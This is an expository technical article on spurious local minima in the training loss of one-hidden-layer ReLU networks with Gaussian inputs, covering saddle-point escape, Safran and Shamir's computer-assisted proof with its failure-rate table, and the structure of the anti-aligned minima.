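# Spurious local minima in one-hidden-layer neural networks, and training objectives designed to remove them

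## One-hidden-layer networks, their training loss and its critical points

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each *neuron* takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The network then adds up the neurons' results, using a second set of weights, to produce the output. Training searches for weights that make the outputs match a given set of labels. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error (the *loss*) fastest. A procedure that only goes downhill can end in a *spurious local minimum*, where no nearby weights give a lower loss but weights elsewhere do. This happens to small networks even on tasks they could perform without error. Theorists have studied why it happens and how to change the training problem to remove these minima.

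### Teacher and student

Let the input be a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates. A network with $n$ hidden neurons, each with a weight vector $b_i$ and an output weight $a_i$, computes

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max\{z,0\}.$$

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron's output is nonzero only for inputs on one side of the hyperplane $b_i\cdot x=0$. Doubling $b_i$ and halving $a_i$ leaves the function unchanged, and most papers remove this freedom by constraining the weights. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, set every output weight to 1. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, allow different positive output weights and, in their simplest case,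 give the teacher weight vectors of length one.

These papers isolate failures of training by using a second network to produce the labels. This *teacher network* has $m$ neurons with fixed weights $b_i^*$ and $a_i^*$. Gradient descent trains a *student network* on the inputs and labels alone. If the student has matched width ($n=m$), it can copy the teacher neuron by neuron and reach a loss of exactly zero. An over-parameterised student ($n>m$) can do the same with its spare output weights set to zero. In ordinary machine learning, a high final error may only mean that the network is too small or that the labels contain mistakes. Neither is possible here, so a loss that stays above zero with unlimited data is a failure of optimisation.

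The inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, so their coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Ge and colleagues point out that a Gaussian with another invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$ reduces to this case, because one can replace $x$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$ and absorb $\Sigma^{1/2}$ into the weight vectors. The standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the loss can depend only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them.

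### Population loss and empirical loss

The *population loss* is the expected squared error over the whole input distribution,

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\hat y(x)-y(x))^2\big].$$

Some papers omit the factor $\tfrac12$, which rescales the loss without moving its critical points. The *empirical loss* is the average of the same squared error over a finite data set. It approaches the population loss as the data set grows, but for a fixed data set the two can be very different.

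*Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1996) constructs $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions for which the squared loss of a single neuron has $\lfloor N/d\rfloor^d$ distinct local minima. The neuron uses the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ instead of the ReLU. In one dimension, each example contributes an error curve that dips at a single value of the weight and is flat far away from it, because the logistic function saturates. If a new example has a very large input, its dip lies close to the origin, where the other examples' errors are nearly constant, and the new curve is already flat at their dips. Adding the curves therefore preserves every minimum, so $N$ examples give $N$ minima. In $d$ dimensions, one places $N/d$ such examples on each coordinate axis and can then choose a minimum for each coordinate separately. For instance, ten examples in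 the plane give $5^2=25$ local minima.

That construction requires that the error on each example stay bounded as the weights grow and that no weight vector fit all the examples. Neither condition holds in the teacher-student setting with ReLUs. The error stays bounded with the logistic function but not with the ReLU. Auer and colleagues proved that a single neuron with an increasing activation has no spurious minima when some weight vector fits all the examples.

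Gradient descent on a ReLU neuron can still get stuck on a finite data set, even when a teacher neuron generated the labels. If $b\cdot x<0$ for every example, the neuron outputs zero on all of them, and small changes to $b$ don't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves $b$ where it is. This cannot happen under a Gaussian input distribution, because a neuron with any nonzero $b$ is active with probability one half.

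The input distribution also affects computational hardness. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied a network that applies one shared weight vector to $k$ separate pieces of the input and averages the results. They proved that finding good weights is NP-complete for every $k\ge 2$ when the inputs are arbitrary, but that gradient descent finds them in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian. They also trained the network on two sets of 800 examples labelled by the same teacher weights. On inputs built from a hard combinatorial puzzle, the training loss stayed near 0.06, not much better than the value of about 0.1 that all-zero weights achieve. On Gaussian inputs, the same optimiser recovered the teacher's weights.

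Work on spurious minima in this setting therefore concentrates on the population loss with Gaussian inputs. Any bad minimum of that loss is a property of the network and the loss function, so more data will not remove it.

### Kinds of critical point

A *critical point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero, so plain gradient descent started there never moves. A *local minimum* is a point with a neighbourhood in which no other point has lower loss. Wherever the loss is differentiable, every local minimum is a critical point. A local minimum is *spurious* if its loss is higher than that of the global minimum. When the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the loss at the global minimum is zero, so a local minimum is spurious exactly when its loss is positive.

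The remaining critical points are local maxima and *saddle points*, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, helps to tell them apart because its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss in different directions. A *strict saddle* is a critical point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downwards along some direction. For example, the function $u^2-v^2$ has a strict saddle at the origin. The definition also includes local maxima with negative curvature, which is harmless because an algorithm that minimizes the loss should leave those points too.

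A saddle is called strict only if second derivatives can detect it. The functions $u^2-v^4$ and $u^2+v^4$ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the origin is a saddle of the first and the minimum of the second. Telling a saddle from a local minimum is NP-hard in general, as Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) note in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, which is why the theory requires saddles to be strict.

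An algorithm that stops after finitely many steps will not hit any of these points exactly. What it can reach is an *approximate local minimum*, a point $\theta$ with

$$\|\nabla L(\theta)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2L(\theta)\big)\ge-\sqrt{\rho\,\varepsilon},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue and $\rho$ bounds how fast the Hessian can change from place to place. The gradient is small and no direction curves down strongly. The square root is there to let one number, $\varepsilon$, control both conditions in matching units. The name promises a little more than the definition delivers: a point near a non-strict saddle also qualifies. Only when all saddles are strict does the exact version, with $\varepsilon=0$, pick out the local minima and nothing else.

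### The ReLU pair formula

With Gaussian inputs one can write the population loss down explicitly. Multiplying out the square leaves only terms of one type, the expected product of two ReLU neurons. For weight vectors $w$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$g(w,v)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)\big]=\frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

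The formula goes back to work by Cho and Saul in 2009. Its derivation needs only the part of $x$ in the plane of $w$ and $v$. In polar coordinates, this part has a uniformly random direction $\phi$, measured from $w$, and an independent length whose square averages 2. Both neurons are active when $\phi$ is between $\theta-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, an arc of width $\pi-\theta$. Integrating $\cos\phi\cos(\phi-\theta)$ over that arc gives half the bracket. Two identical neurons have $g=\|w\|^2/2$. Perpendicular neurons have $g=\|w\|\|v\|/2\pi$, which is not zero because both are active on a quarter of the inputs. Opposite neurons have $g=0$ because they are never active together.

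The whole loss is then a finite sum,

$$L=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,g(b_i,b_j)-2\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j^*\,g(b_i,b_j^*)+\sum_{i,j}a_i^*a_j^*\,g(b_i^*,b_j^*)\Big].$$

If the output weights are positive, the first sum pushes student neurons away from one another and the second pulls each of them towards the teacher's neurons. The third sum is constant.

### One neuron has no spurious minimum

Take one student neuron $w$, one teacher neuron $v\neq0$, and both output weights equal to 1. The loss is $\tfrac14\|w\|^2+\tfrac14\|v\|^2-g(w,v)$, and for $w\neq 0$ its gradient is

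$$\nabla L(w)=\tfrac12 w-\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\|v\|\sin\theta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}+(\pi-\theta)\,v\Big),$$

which agrees with the closed form that Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, derived by a different route. To find where it vanishes, go through the angles. If $\theta$ lies strictly between $0$ and $\pi$, then $w$ and $v$ point along different lines, and the $v$ term, with its nonzero coefficient $\pi-\theta$, has nothing to cancel it. If $\theta=\pi$, the gradient is $\tfrac12w$, which is not zero. If $\theta=0$, it is $\tfrac12(w-v)$. So the only solution is $w=v$.

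That leaves the origin, where the loss has a kink and no gradient exists. Move away from it a distance $r$ in a direction at angle $\theta$ to $v$, and the loss is

$$L=\tfrac14\|v\|^2-\frac{\|v\|\,h(\theta)}{2\pi}\,r+\tfrac14r^2,\qquad h(\theta)=\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta.$$

The function $h$ decreases steadily from $\pi$ at $\theta=0$ to zero at $\theta=\pi$, so it is positive for all $\theta<\pi$. Moving away from the origin therefore initially lowers the loss in every direction except the one opposite $v$, where the loss rises like $\tfrac14r^2$. The origin is not a local minimum, and the one-neuron problem has no spurious minimum.

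For any reasonable step size, each step of gradient descent replaces $w$ with a positive multiple of $w$ plus a positive multiple of $v$, so the angle between $w$ and $v$ shrinks. Brutzkus and Globerson used this to prove convergence from almost every random start. Tian had a weaker guarantee, a success probability of just under one half from a small random start, because his argument requires $w$ to begin inside the ball of radius $\|v\|$ around $v$. The one half is due to his method of proof, since the landscape has no second local minimum where the other starts could end up.

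However, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) found in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* that just adding a trainable bias inside the ReLU changes the set of critical points, and that gradient descent then fails in some cases.

### Two neurons and permutation symmetry

A network with two or more neurons has a symmetry. Its output is a sum over the neurons, so their order does not matter, and a student that copies the teacher's neurons in any order has zero loss. With $m$ distinct teacher neurons there are $m!$ such solutions, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$ for $m=20$.

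This alone shows that the loss is not convex, because a convex function that is never negative and is zero at several points is also zero everywhere between them, while this loss can be positive between two solutions. For example, a teacher with two perpendicular neurons $b_1^*$ and $b_2^*$ of length one and output weights 1 has the solutions $(b_1^*,b_2^*)$ and $(b_2^*,b_1^*)$. Halfway between them, both student neurons equal $\tfrac12(b_1^*+b_2^*)$, and together they compute $\mathrm{ReLU}\big((b_1^*+b_2^*)\cdot x\big)$, which differs from the teacher's output whenever exactly one teacher neuron is active. By the pair formula, the loss there is $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.091$, while it is zero at both solutions.

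However, a ridge between two perfect solutions can contain a saddle point without there being a bad local minimum, and Tian located such a saddle in this example. If both student neurons start at the same multiple of $b_1^*+b_2^*$, they receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and converge to the saddle, where each is about $0.534\,(b_1^*+b_2^*)$ and the loss is about 0.089. If the first neuron instead starts at $x\,b_1^*+y\,b_2^*$ and the second at $y\,b_1^*+x\,b_2^*$, with $0\le y<x\le1$, they separate and converge to $b_1^*$ and $b_2^*$, however small the difference between $x$ and $y$.

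Symmetry does not force a loss to have spurious minima, as a related problem shows. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) studies how to recover $d$ unknown perpendicular unit vectors from a four-dimensional array built from them. Reordering the vectors or changing their signs gives an equally good answer, so there are $2^d\,d!$ correct answers. The paper gives an objective whose local minima are all correct answers and whose saddles are all strict. A loss with permutation symmetry can't be expected to have a single minimum, but it is reasonable to hope that all its local minima are equally low.

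### Why strict saddles do not stop training

A loss with $m!$ equally good minima has many saddle points between them, so the argument requires that gradient descent not get stuck at one. At a strict saddle, the loss has negative curvature $-\gamma$ along some direction. If the current point is displaced from the saddle by $s$ along that direction, a gradient step of size $\eta$ turns $s$ into $(1+\eta\gamma)s$. The displacement therefore grows geometrically unless it is exactly zero, and a small perturbation is enough to make it nonzero. With $\eta\gamma=0.01$, a displacement of one millionth reaches size 1 after about 1,400 steps, if the curvature stays the same that far out.

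Stochastic gradient descent is already noisy because it estimates each gradient from a few random examples. Ge and colleagues added a small random vector at every step so that the noise acts in every direction, and proved that the method ends near a local minimum after a polynomial number of steps. They assume a quantitative form of strictness: at every point, either the gradient is large, or some direction has clearly negative curvature, or a well-shaped local minimum is close by. In the first case, an ordinary step lowers the loss. In the second, the noise moves the iterate slightly along the downhill direction and the following steps amplify this movement, which lowers the expected loss by an amount of order $\eta$, the step size, within about $1/\eta$ steps. Since the loss is bounded, the third case must occur within about $1/\eta^2$ steps, and once near a minimum the iterates very probably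 stay there.

Their step count grew at least like $d^4$, which is useless for large networks. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, brought the dependence on dimension down to a power of its logarithm. Their algorithm is gradient descent with a random kick whenever the gradient has become small, and it reaches an approximate local minimum in about

$$\frac{\ell\,(L_0-L_{\min})}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log^4 d$$

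steps, where $\ell$ bounds how fast the gradient can change, $L_0$ is the loss at the start and $L_{\min}$ the lowest possible loss (a few further quantities sit inside the logarithm). Apart from the logarithm, this is the time plain gradient descent needs merely to find a small gradient. The proof looks at the ball from which the kick draws its random point. The starting points that would remain stuck form a thin, warped pancake across the ball. Two points in it cannot lie far apart along the escape direction, so its volume is tiny and a random kick almost surely misses it. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues later extended the analysis to stochastic gradients, at a cost of about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps.

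Adding noise matters in practice because it can help gradient descent escape strict saddles much faster. Without noise, gradient descent from a random start still avoids strict saddles with probability one if it converges. But *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) gives examples in which the escape takes exponentially long without noise and only polynomial time with it.

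Together, these results show that training succeeds if all local minima are global and all saddles are strict. The algorithm reaches an approximate local minimum. By the quantitative form of strictness, this point is near a true local minimum, which is also global. The argument does not require a carefully chosen starting point.

The theorems that use this condition also assume that the gradient and the Hessian change at a bounded rate. The ReLU loss violates this assumption wherever a student neuron's weight vector is zero. A loss that grows like a fourth power of the weights violates it far from the origin, but this is less serious because *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) covers losses whose smoothness is controlled by the initial value of the loss.

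The condition is not necessary either. The shared-weight network of Brutzkus and Globerson has a non-strict saddle on the side opposite the teacher, so the general theorems do not apply, and they proved directly that gradient descent avoids this saddle. Still, it is the condition we would most like a training loss to satisfy, and several other nonconvex problems, including matrix completion and phase retrieval, have no spurious minima under suitable assumptions. The squared loss of a matched-width ReLU student does not satisfy it in general, since Safran and Shamir proved that spurious local minima exist for every width from six to twenty neurons.

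## Proof that the ordinary squared loss has spurious local minima

In 2017 it was still reasonable to hope that the squared loss of a matched-width student has no spurious minima, because Gaussian inputs and a teacher that the student can copy seemed as favourable a setting as other nonconvex problems known to have none. The positive results so far covered only a single neuron, needed a start close to the teacher's weights, or, like Tian's analysis of two neurons, ruled out critical points only in part of the weight space. In experiments, however, Livni and colleagues had found in 2014 that gradient methods can do poorly on this problem, and Ge, Lee and Ma saw the same in a 50-dimensional simulation. A failed run doesn't prove that a spurious minimum exists, because the optimiser might be moving slowly past a saddle that it would eventually leave. Safran and Shamir found a way to prove, starting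 from failed runs, that spurious minima do exist.

### The theorem

The teacher has $m$ orthonormal weight vectors in $m$ dimensions, and its output weights all equal 1. The student has $n$ neurons whose output weights are also fixed at 1, so training adjusts only the weight vectors. The loss is the population loss with the factor $\tfrac12$.

Safran and Shamir proved that the ordinary squared loss has spurious local minima when $n=m$ for every width from 6 to 20, and when $n=m+1$ for $m=8$ and every $m$ from 10 to 19. Below width 6, gradient descent always seemed to reach the global minimum, so they had no candidate spurious minima to examine, and the theorem does not cover those widths.

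This teacher looks easy to learn from, since its neurons are equally important and their weight vectors are perpendicular. Which perpendicular vectors we choose makes no difference, because rotating the teacher only rotates the loss. The local minima remain when the student's output weights are trained instead of held at 1. For $a_i>0$ we have $a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i\cdot x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_ib_i\cdot x)$, so the loss depends only on the products $a_ib_i$.

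### From a failed run to a proof

The pair formula gives the gradient of this loss in closed form, but nobody knew a formula for the points where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent can only find a point where the gradient is very small. The proof shows that a true local minimum must lie extremely close to such a point.

Let $W$ be the student's weights at the end of a run, written as one long vector. Suppose that the gradient at $W$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is at least $\lambda>0$, and that the third derivative in any direction is at most $B$ near $W$. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance $t$ in any direction changes the loss by at least

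$$-\varepsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3.$$

At very short distances the first term can dominate, so the loss may fall slightly. At long distances the cubic term makes the bound useless. In between there is a range where the quadratic term wins and the loss must be higher than at $W$. Safran and Shamir took a distance just inside the lower end of that range,

$$r=\frac{3\lambda-\sqrt{9\lambda^2-25B\varepsilon}}{2B},$$

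which exists if $9\lambda^2\ge 25B\varepsilon$ and is roughly $2\varepsilon/\lambda$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius $r$ around $W$ than at its centre. A continuous function has a lowest point on a closed ball, and here that point cannot be on the surface, since the centre is lower. It is therefore inside the ball, which makes it a local minimum.

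At width 6, $\lambda$ is about 0.0047 and the formula for $B$ below gives about 59, so the argument works if the gradient's norm is less than about $1.3\times10^{-7}$. The runs met this condition easily, since they stopped only when the gradient for each neuron was below $10^{-9}$. The ball for the width-6 candidate has radius $1.12\times10^{-7}$.

The last step is to show that the local minimum in the ball is not global. If the Hessian's norm is at most $H$ in the ball, the gradient's norm there is at most $\varepsilon+Hr$, so the loss changes by at most $r(\varepsilon+Hr)$ between the centre and any other point. At width 6, $H$ is about 29 and the change is less than $10^{-12}$. The loss at the centre is 0.025, so it cannot reach zero anywhere in the ball.

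A computer calculation of these quantities is a proof only if rounding errors cannot affect the conclusion. Safran and Shamir therefore computed the bounds with symbolic software that guarantees as many digits as the user asks for. The gradient needs only elementary operations. For the third derivative they derived the bound

$$B=\frac{n}{\pi\beta_{\min}^2}\Big(\sqrt2\,(n-1)(\beta_{\max}+\beta_{\min})+m\Big),$$

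where $\beta_{\min}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest student weight vectors anywhere in the region considered. There is a risk of circularity here, since $r$ depends on $B$ and $B$ depends on the region. They avoided it by fixing a larger ball first, with a radius of one thousandth of the longest weight vector, and then checking that $r$ came out smaller. They also checked that no ball contained a point where a student neuron is zero or two student neurons coincide, because the loss is not smooth enough there for the Taylor argument.

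The hardest part was bounding the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian $A$ from below. A standard numerical routine factorises $A$ approximately as $UDU^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the approximate eigenvalues and $U$ is orthogonal up to rounding error. Safran and Shamir bounded the error of this computation rather than repeating it symbolically. They measured exactly how far $UDU^\top$ is from $A$ and how far $U$ is from orthogonal. By Weyl's inequality, a symmetric perturbation of norm $\delta$ moves each eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix by at most $\delta$. Subtracting the total error from the smallest entry of $D$ therefore gives a rigorous lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. Checking one candidate took from under a minute to a few hours.

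The method can certify only minima at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. A spurious minimum with a flat direction would fail the test, so a candidate that fails may still be a spurious minimum.

### Higher dimensions and random teachers

The theorem so far assumes as many input coordinates as teacher neurons, but the minima remain in any larger dimension $d$. Adding zeros to all the weight vectors leaves the loss and the length of the gradient unchanged, so it remains to rule out that the loss curves downwards along one of the new coordinates. Safran and Shamir showed that each new coordinate contributes the same $n\times n$ block to the Hessian, with entries that depend only on the lengths of the neurons and the angles between them. If the block for one extra coordinate has only positive eigenvalues, so do all the others. They therefore ran the check in $m+1$ dimensions, which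 covers every higher dimension.

The second extension is to teachers whose weight vectors are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. In high dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, so after a rotation and a rescaling the teacher is a slightly perturbed version of the orthonormal one. The ball argument still holds under a small perturbation because the loss on the sphere was strictly higher than at the centre, the loss inside was strictly above zero, and both remain true if the loss function changes by less than these margins. Spurious minima therefore exist with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(d)}$ over the choice of teacher, for the same pairs of widths. The same reasoning applies to any distribution that produces nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length.

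Safran and Shamir did not say how large $d$ has to be. At width 6, the ball argument works only if the gradient error is below about $10^{-7}$, while the cosines between random teacher neurons shrink like $1/\sqrt d$. I estimate that the proof as it stands needs $d$ to be roughly $10^{14}$. The minima probably still exist in much lower dimensions, since the bound on the third derivative is crude.

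### How often gradient descent ends in a spurious minimum

Safran and Shamir also measured how often this happens. For every pair of widths with $m\le n\le20$, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times with step size 0.1. They drew each initial weight vector from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/m$ per coordinate, a standard choice. They counted a run as a success if the final loss was below 0.001. No run ended between 0.001 and 0.01, so successes and failures were easy to tell apart. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a certified spurious minimum and the average loss there.

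| Teacher neurons $m$ | Share of runs, $n=m$ | Average loss, $n=m$ | Share of runs, $n=m+1$ | Average loss, $n=m+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | none | – |
| 7 | 5.5% | 0.023 | none | – |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% | 0.021 |
| 9 | 21.8% | 0.020 | none | – |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.1% | 0.018 |
| 11 | 45.5% | 0.022 | 0.1% | 0.017 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 | 0.3% | 0.016 |
| 13 | 73.0% | 0.022 | 1.5% | 0.038 |
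| 14 | 73.6% | 0.023 | 5.5% | 0.033 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 10.1% | 0.032 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 0.027 | 18.0% | 0.031 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 0.027 | 20.9% | 0.031 |
| 18 | 90.0% | 0.029 | 36.9% | 0.028 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.031 | 49.1% | 0.027 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.033 | not run | – |

The true failure rates are slightly higher for three pairs, because the check was inconclusive for 0.9% of runs at $(m,n)=(20,20)$, 0.1% at $(15,16)$ and 2.4% at $(17,18)$.

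The losses are small compared with the variation in the labels. The output of a ReLU neuron with a unit weight vector has variance $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$, and the outputs of perpendicular neurons are independent, so the labels have variance $0.341\,m$. Because the loss includes a factor of $\tfrac12$, a stuck student leaves about 2.5% of this variance unexplained at width 6 and about 1% at width 20. It predicts the labels fairly well but has not recovered the teacher. In the width-6 minimum, for example, one of the six student neurons points roughly away from the teacher neuron it should match.

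One extra neuron makes failure much rarer, and none of the runs with $n\ge m+2$ ended in a spurious minimum. If none of 1,000 runs fails, the probability of failure at that size is probably below 0.3%, but a spurious minimum may still exist. The pair $(9,10)$ produced no failures, while $(8,9)$ and $(10,11)$ produced one each, so its absence from the theorem may well be luck. The rise in the failure rate with size is a bigger problem. With one extra neuron, the rate stayed at or below 0.3% up to $m=12$ and then climbed to 49.1% at $m=19$. Stopping at $m=12$ would have suggested that one extra neuron is practically enough. The experiment can't rule out a similar rise beyond width 20 with two extra neurons. Safran and Shamir conjectured only that the minima disappear when $n$ is sufficiently larger than $m$.

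Later proofs have settled some of what the experiment left open. Arjevani and Field (2021) proved in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that, when the student and teacher have the same width, the orthonormal teacher produces spurious minima at every width from 9 upwards. They also treated the width as a continuous variable and found that one family of critical points changes from saddles to minima at about 5.71, which fits the experiment's first failures at width 6. For wider students, *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that two extra neurons remove several infinite families of these minima. But Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, with three neurons in two dimensions, whose spurious minima persist at every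 student width from three upwards.

### Existence and reachability

A spurious minimum matters in practice only if training ends there, which depends on the starting point and the algorithm. *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) proves, for one network, that a spurious minimum exists and that gradient descent often avoids it. The network is the shared-weight network of Brutzkus and Globerson, except that training also adjusts the output weights. It computes $\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot z_j)$, where $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are pieces of the input, $w$ is a shared weight vector of length one, and the $a_j$ are the output weights. The teacher has the same form, with weights $w^*$ and $a^*$.

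Let $\phi$ be the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. Du and colleagues showed that gradient descent turns $w$ towards $w^*$ when the inner product $a\cdot a^*$ is positive and away from it when the product is negative. Training can therefore end either at the global minimum, where $\phi=0$ and $a=a^*$, or at a point where $w$ is exactly opposite to $w^*$ ($\phi=\pi$) and the output weights have adapted to that direction. In the second case, if the teacher's output weights sum to zero, the student ends with $a=-a^*/(\pi-1)$. The sign errors in $w$ and $a$ then partly cancel, because $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ increases with $z$ just as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ does. The fit still leaves about 78% of the variance of the labels unexplained, far more than the minima of Safran and Shamir do.

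To bound the probability of success, Du and colleagues drew $w$ uniformly from the unit sphere and $a$ uniformly from a small ball, and considered the four equally likely starting points $(\pm w,\pm a)$. At least one of them has $\phi<\pi/2$ and $a\cdot a^*>0$. They proved that both conditions then hold throughout training, so gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches the global minimum in polynomial time. A random start therefore succeeds with probability at least $1/4$. If the teacher's output weights nearly cancel, another of the four points leads to the spurious minimum, so a random start also fails with probability at least $1/4$.

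The measured success rates, from 5,000 random starts per setting, range from 0.50 to 1. The rate is 0.50 when the teacher's output weights sum to zero. In that case the ball for $a$ shrinks to the single point $a=0$, and the first step makes $a\cdot a^*$ positive exactly when $\phi<\pi/2$, which is true of half of all starts. The rate rises as the output weights become more alike. Du and colleagues left open how it depends on the number of pieces $k$, but their figures suggest that what matters is the ratio

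$$\rho=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j^*\big)^2}{k\,\|a^*\|^2},$$

which is 0 when the output weights cancel and 1 when they are all equal. Three settings with $\rho=1/4$, for 36, 64 and 100 pieces, gave rates of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.90. One can also work out from their gradient formula that, for large $k$, the point opposite the teacher is a local minimum only if $\rho$ is below about $1/\pi\approx0.32$. Above that value it is a saddle, and in the experiments every start with a larger $\rho$ succeeded.

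Restarts solve the problem for this network. If each independent start succeeds with probability at least $1/4$, the probability that $N$ starts all fail is at most $(3/4)^N$, which is below 1% for $N=17$. Trying all four sign combinations of a single draw works too. A successful start is easy to recognise because the loss goes to zero.

Adding noise during training can also help gradient descent escape the spurious minimum. In *Towards Understanding the Importance of Noise in Training Neural Networks*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that gradient descent on the same network reaches the global minimum with high probability, whatever the initial direction of $w$, if one adds strong noise to the weights and gradually reduces it. In their experiments, they started at the spurious minimum, and all 1,000 runs in every setting escaped. This noise is much stronger than the small perturbation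 that lets gradient descent escape a saddle. At first it could be up to 36 times as long as $w$, which in effect smooths the loss until the spurious minimum disappears.

Neither guarantee carries over to the fully connected network of Safran and Shamir. Restarts are efficient only if the probability of success stays above some fixed value as the network grows, and nobody has proved such a bound for that network. At width 20, about 5% of their runs succeeded, so success would take about twenty starts on average. The success rate was still falling at that width, and their figures suggest that it tends to zero. If it does, the average number of restarts needed grows without limit.

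## What the spurious minima look like and what holds them in place

At width 6, the three failed runs of Safran and Shamir all ended at the same point, apart from the order of the neurons. If the axes point along the teacher's weight vectors $b_1^*,\dots,b_6^*$, the first two student vectors there are

$$b_1=(-0.6015,\;0.2245,\;0.2245,\;0.2245,\;0.2245,\;0.2245),$$
$$b_2=(0.3080,\;0.9867,\,-0.0504,\,-0.0504,\,-0.0504,\,-0.0504).$$

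The vectors $b_3,\dots,b_6$ look like $b_2$, each with its large entry on its own axis. Five student neurons therefore nearly match their teacher neurons, at an angle of about 18°. The first neuron is *anti-aligned*, at an angle of 140° to $b_1^*$, the only teacher vector that no other student neuron matches. The other five all lean towards $b_1^*$.

### The even half and the linear half

The six student vectors add up to about $(0.94, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01)$, and the teacher's vectors add up to $(1,1,1,1,1,1)$. This near agreement matters because

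$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z.$$

The first term is even, so it stays the same when $z$ changes sign, and the second is linear. Even and odd functions of a Gaussian input are uncorrelated, so the loss splits into two separate errors:

$$L=\tfrac18\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_i|b_i\cdot x|-\sum_i|b_i^*\cdot x|\Big)^2\Big]+\tfrac18\,\Big\|\sum_i b_i-\sum_i b_i^*\Big\|^2.$$

The linear error depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, so one neuron's weights can offset an error in another's. At the width-6 minimum, the linear error contributes about 0.0005 of the 0.025 loss, and the even half contributes the remaining 98%.

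Reversing the first neuron of a perfect student shows how such a point arises. The even half is still right, because $|b\cdot x|$ does not depend on the sign of $b$. But the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, so the output is too low by exactly $x_1$ and the loss is $\tfrac12$. The other five neurons can compensate if they tilt, meaning that $c$ is added to the first coordinate of each. Each then adds roughly $c\,x_1$ to the output when it is active. On average half of them are active, so together they add $\tfrac52c\,x_1$, and $c=0.4$ restores the missing term. In the actual minimum the first neuron is only $-0.60$ along its axis, so a smaller tilt of 0.31 is enough. The loss there is one twentieth of its value before the tilt.

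The student is close to a mirror image of the teacher. The mirror is perpendicular to $b_1^*-\tfrac15(b_2^*+\dots+b_6^*)$ and contains the sum of the teacher's vectors. Reflection sends $b_1^*$ to $(-0.67, 0.33,\dots,0.33)$ and $b_2^*$ to $(0.33, 0.93, -0.07,\dots,-0.07)$. These vectors resemble the printed ones, and by the pair formula their loss is 0.028, not much above the minimum's 0.025. Like any reflection, this one preserves all lengths and angles among the vectors. It also preserves their sum, so the linear half is exactly right.

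### Why the anti-aligned neuron does not turn round

Once the other neurons supply the missing $x_1$, the function left for the first neuron to fit is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-x_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1).$$

With the other neurons held fixed, the first neuron faces a one-neuron problem whose teacher is $-b_1^*$. That problem has no spurious minimum, and gradient descent on it leads to $-b_1^*$. The reversed direction is optimal for the first neuron because the other neurons supply the missing $x_1$. They cannot return to their correct directions while the first stays reversed, because the output would lose that $x_1$.

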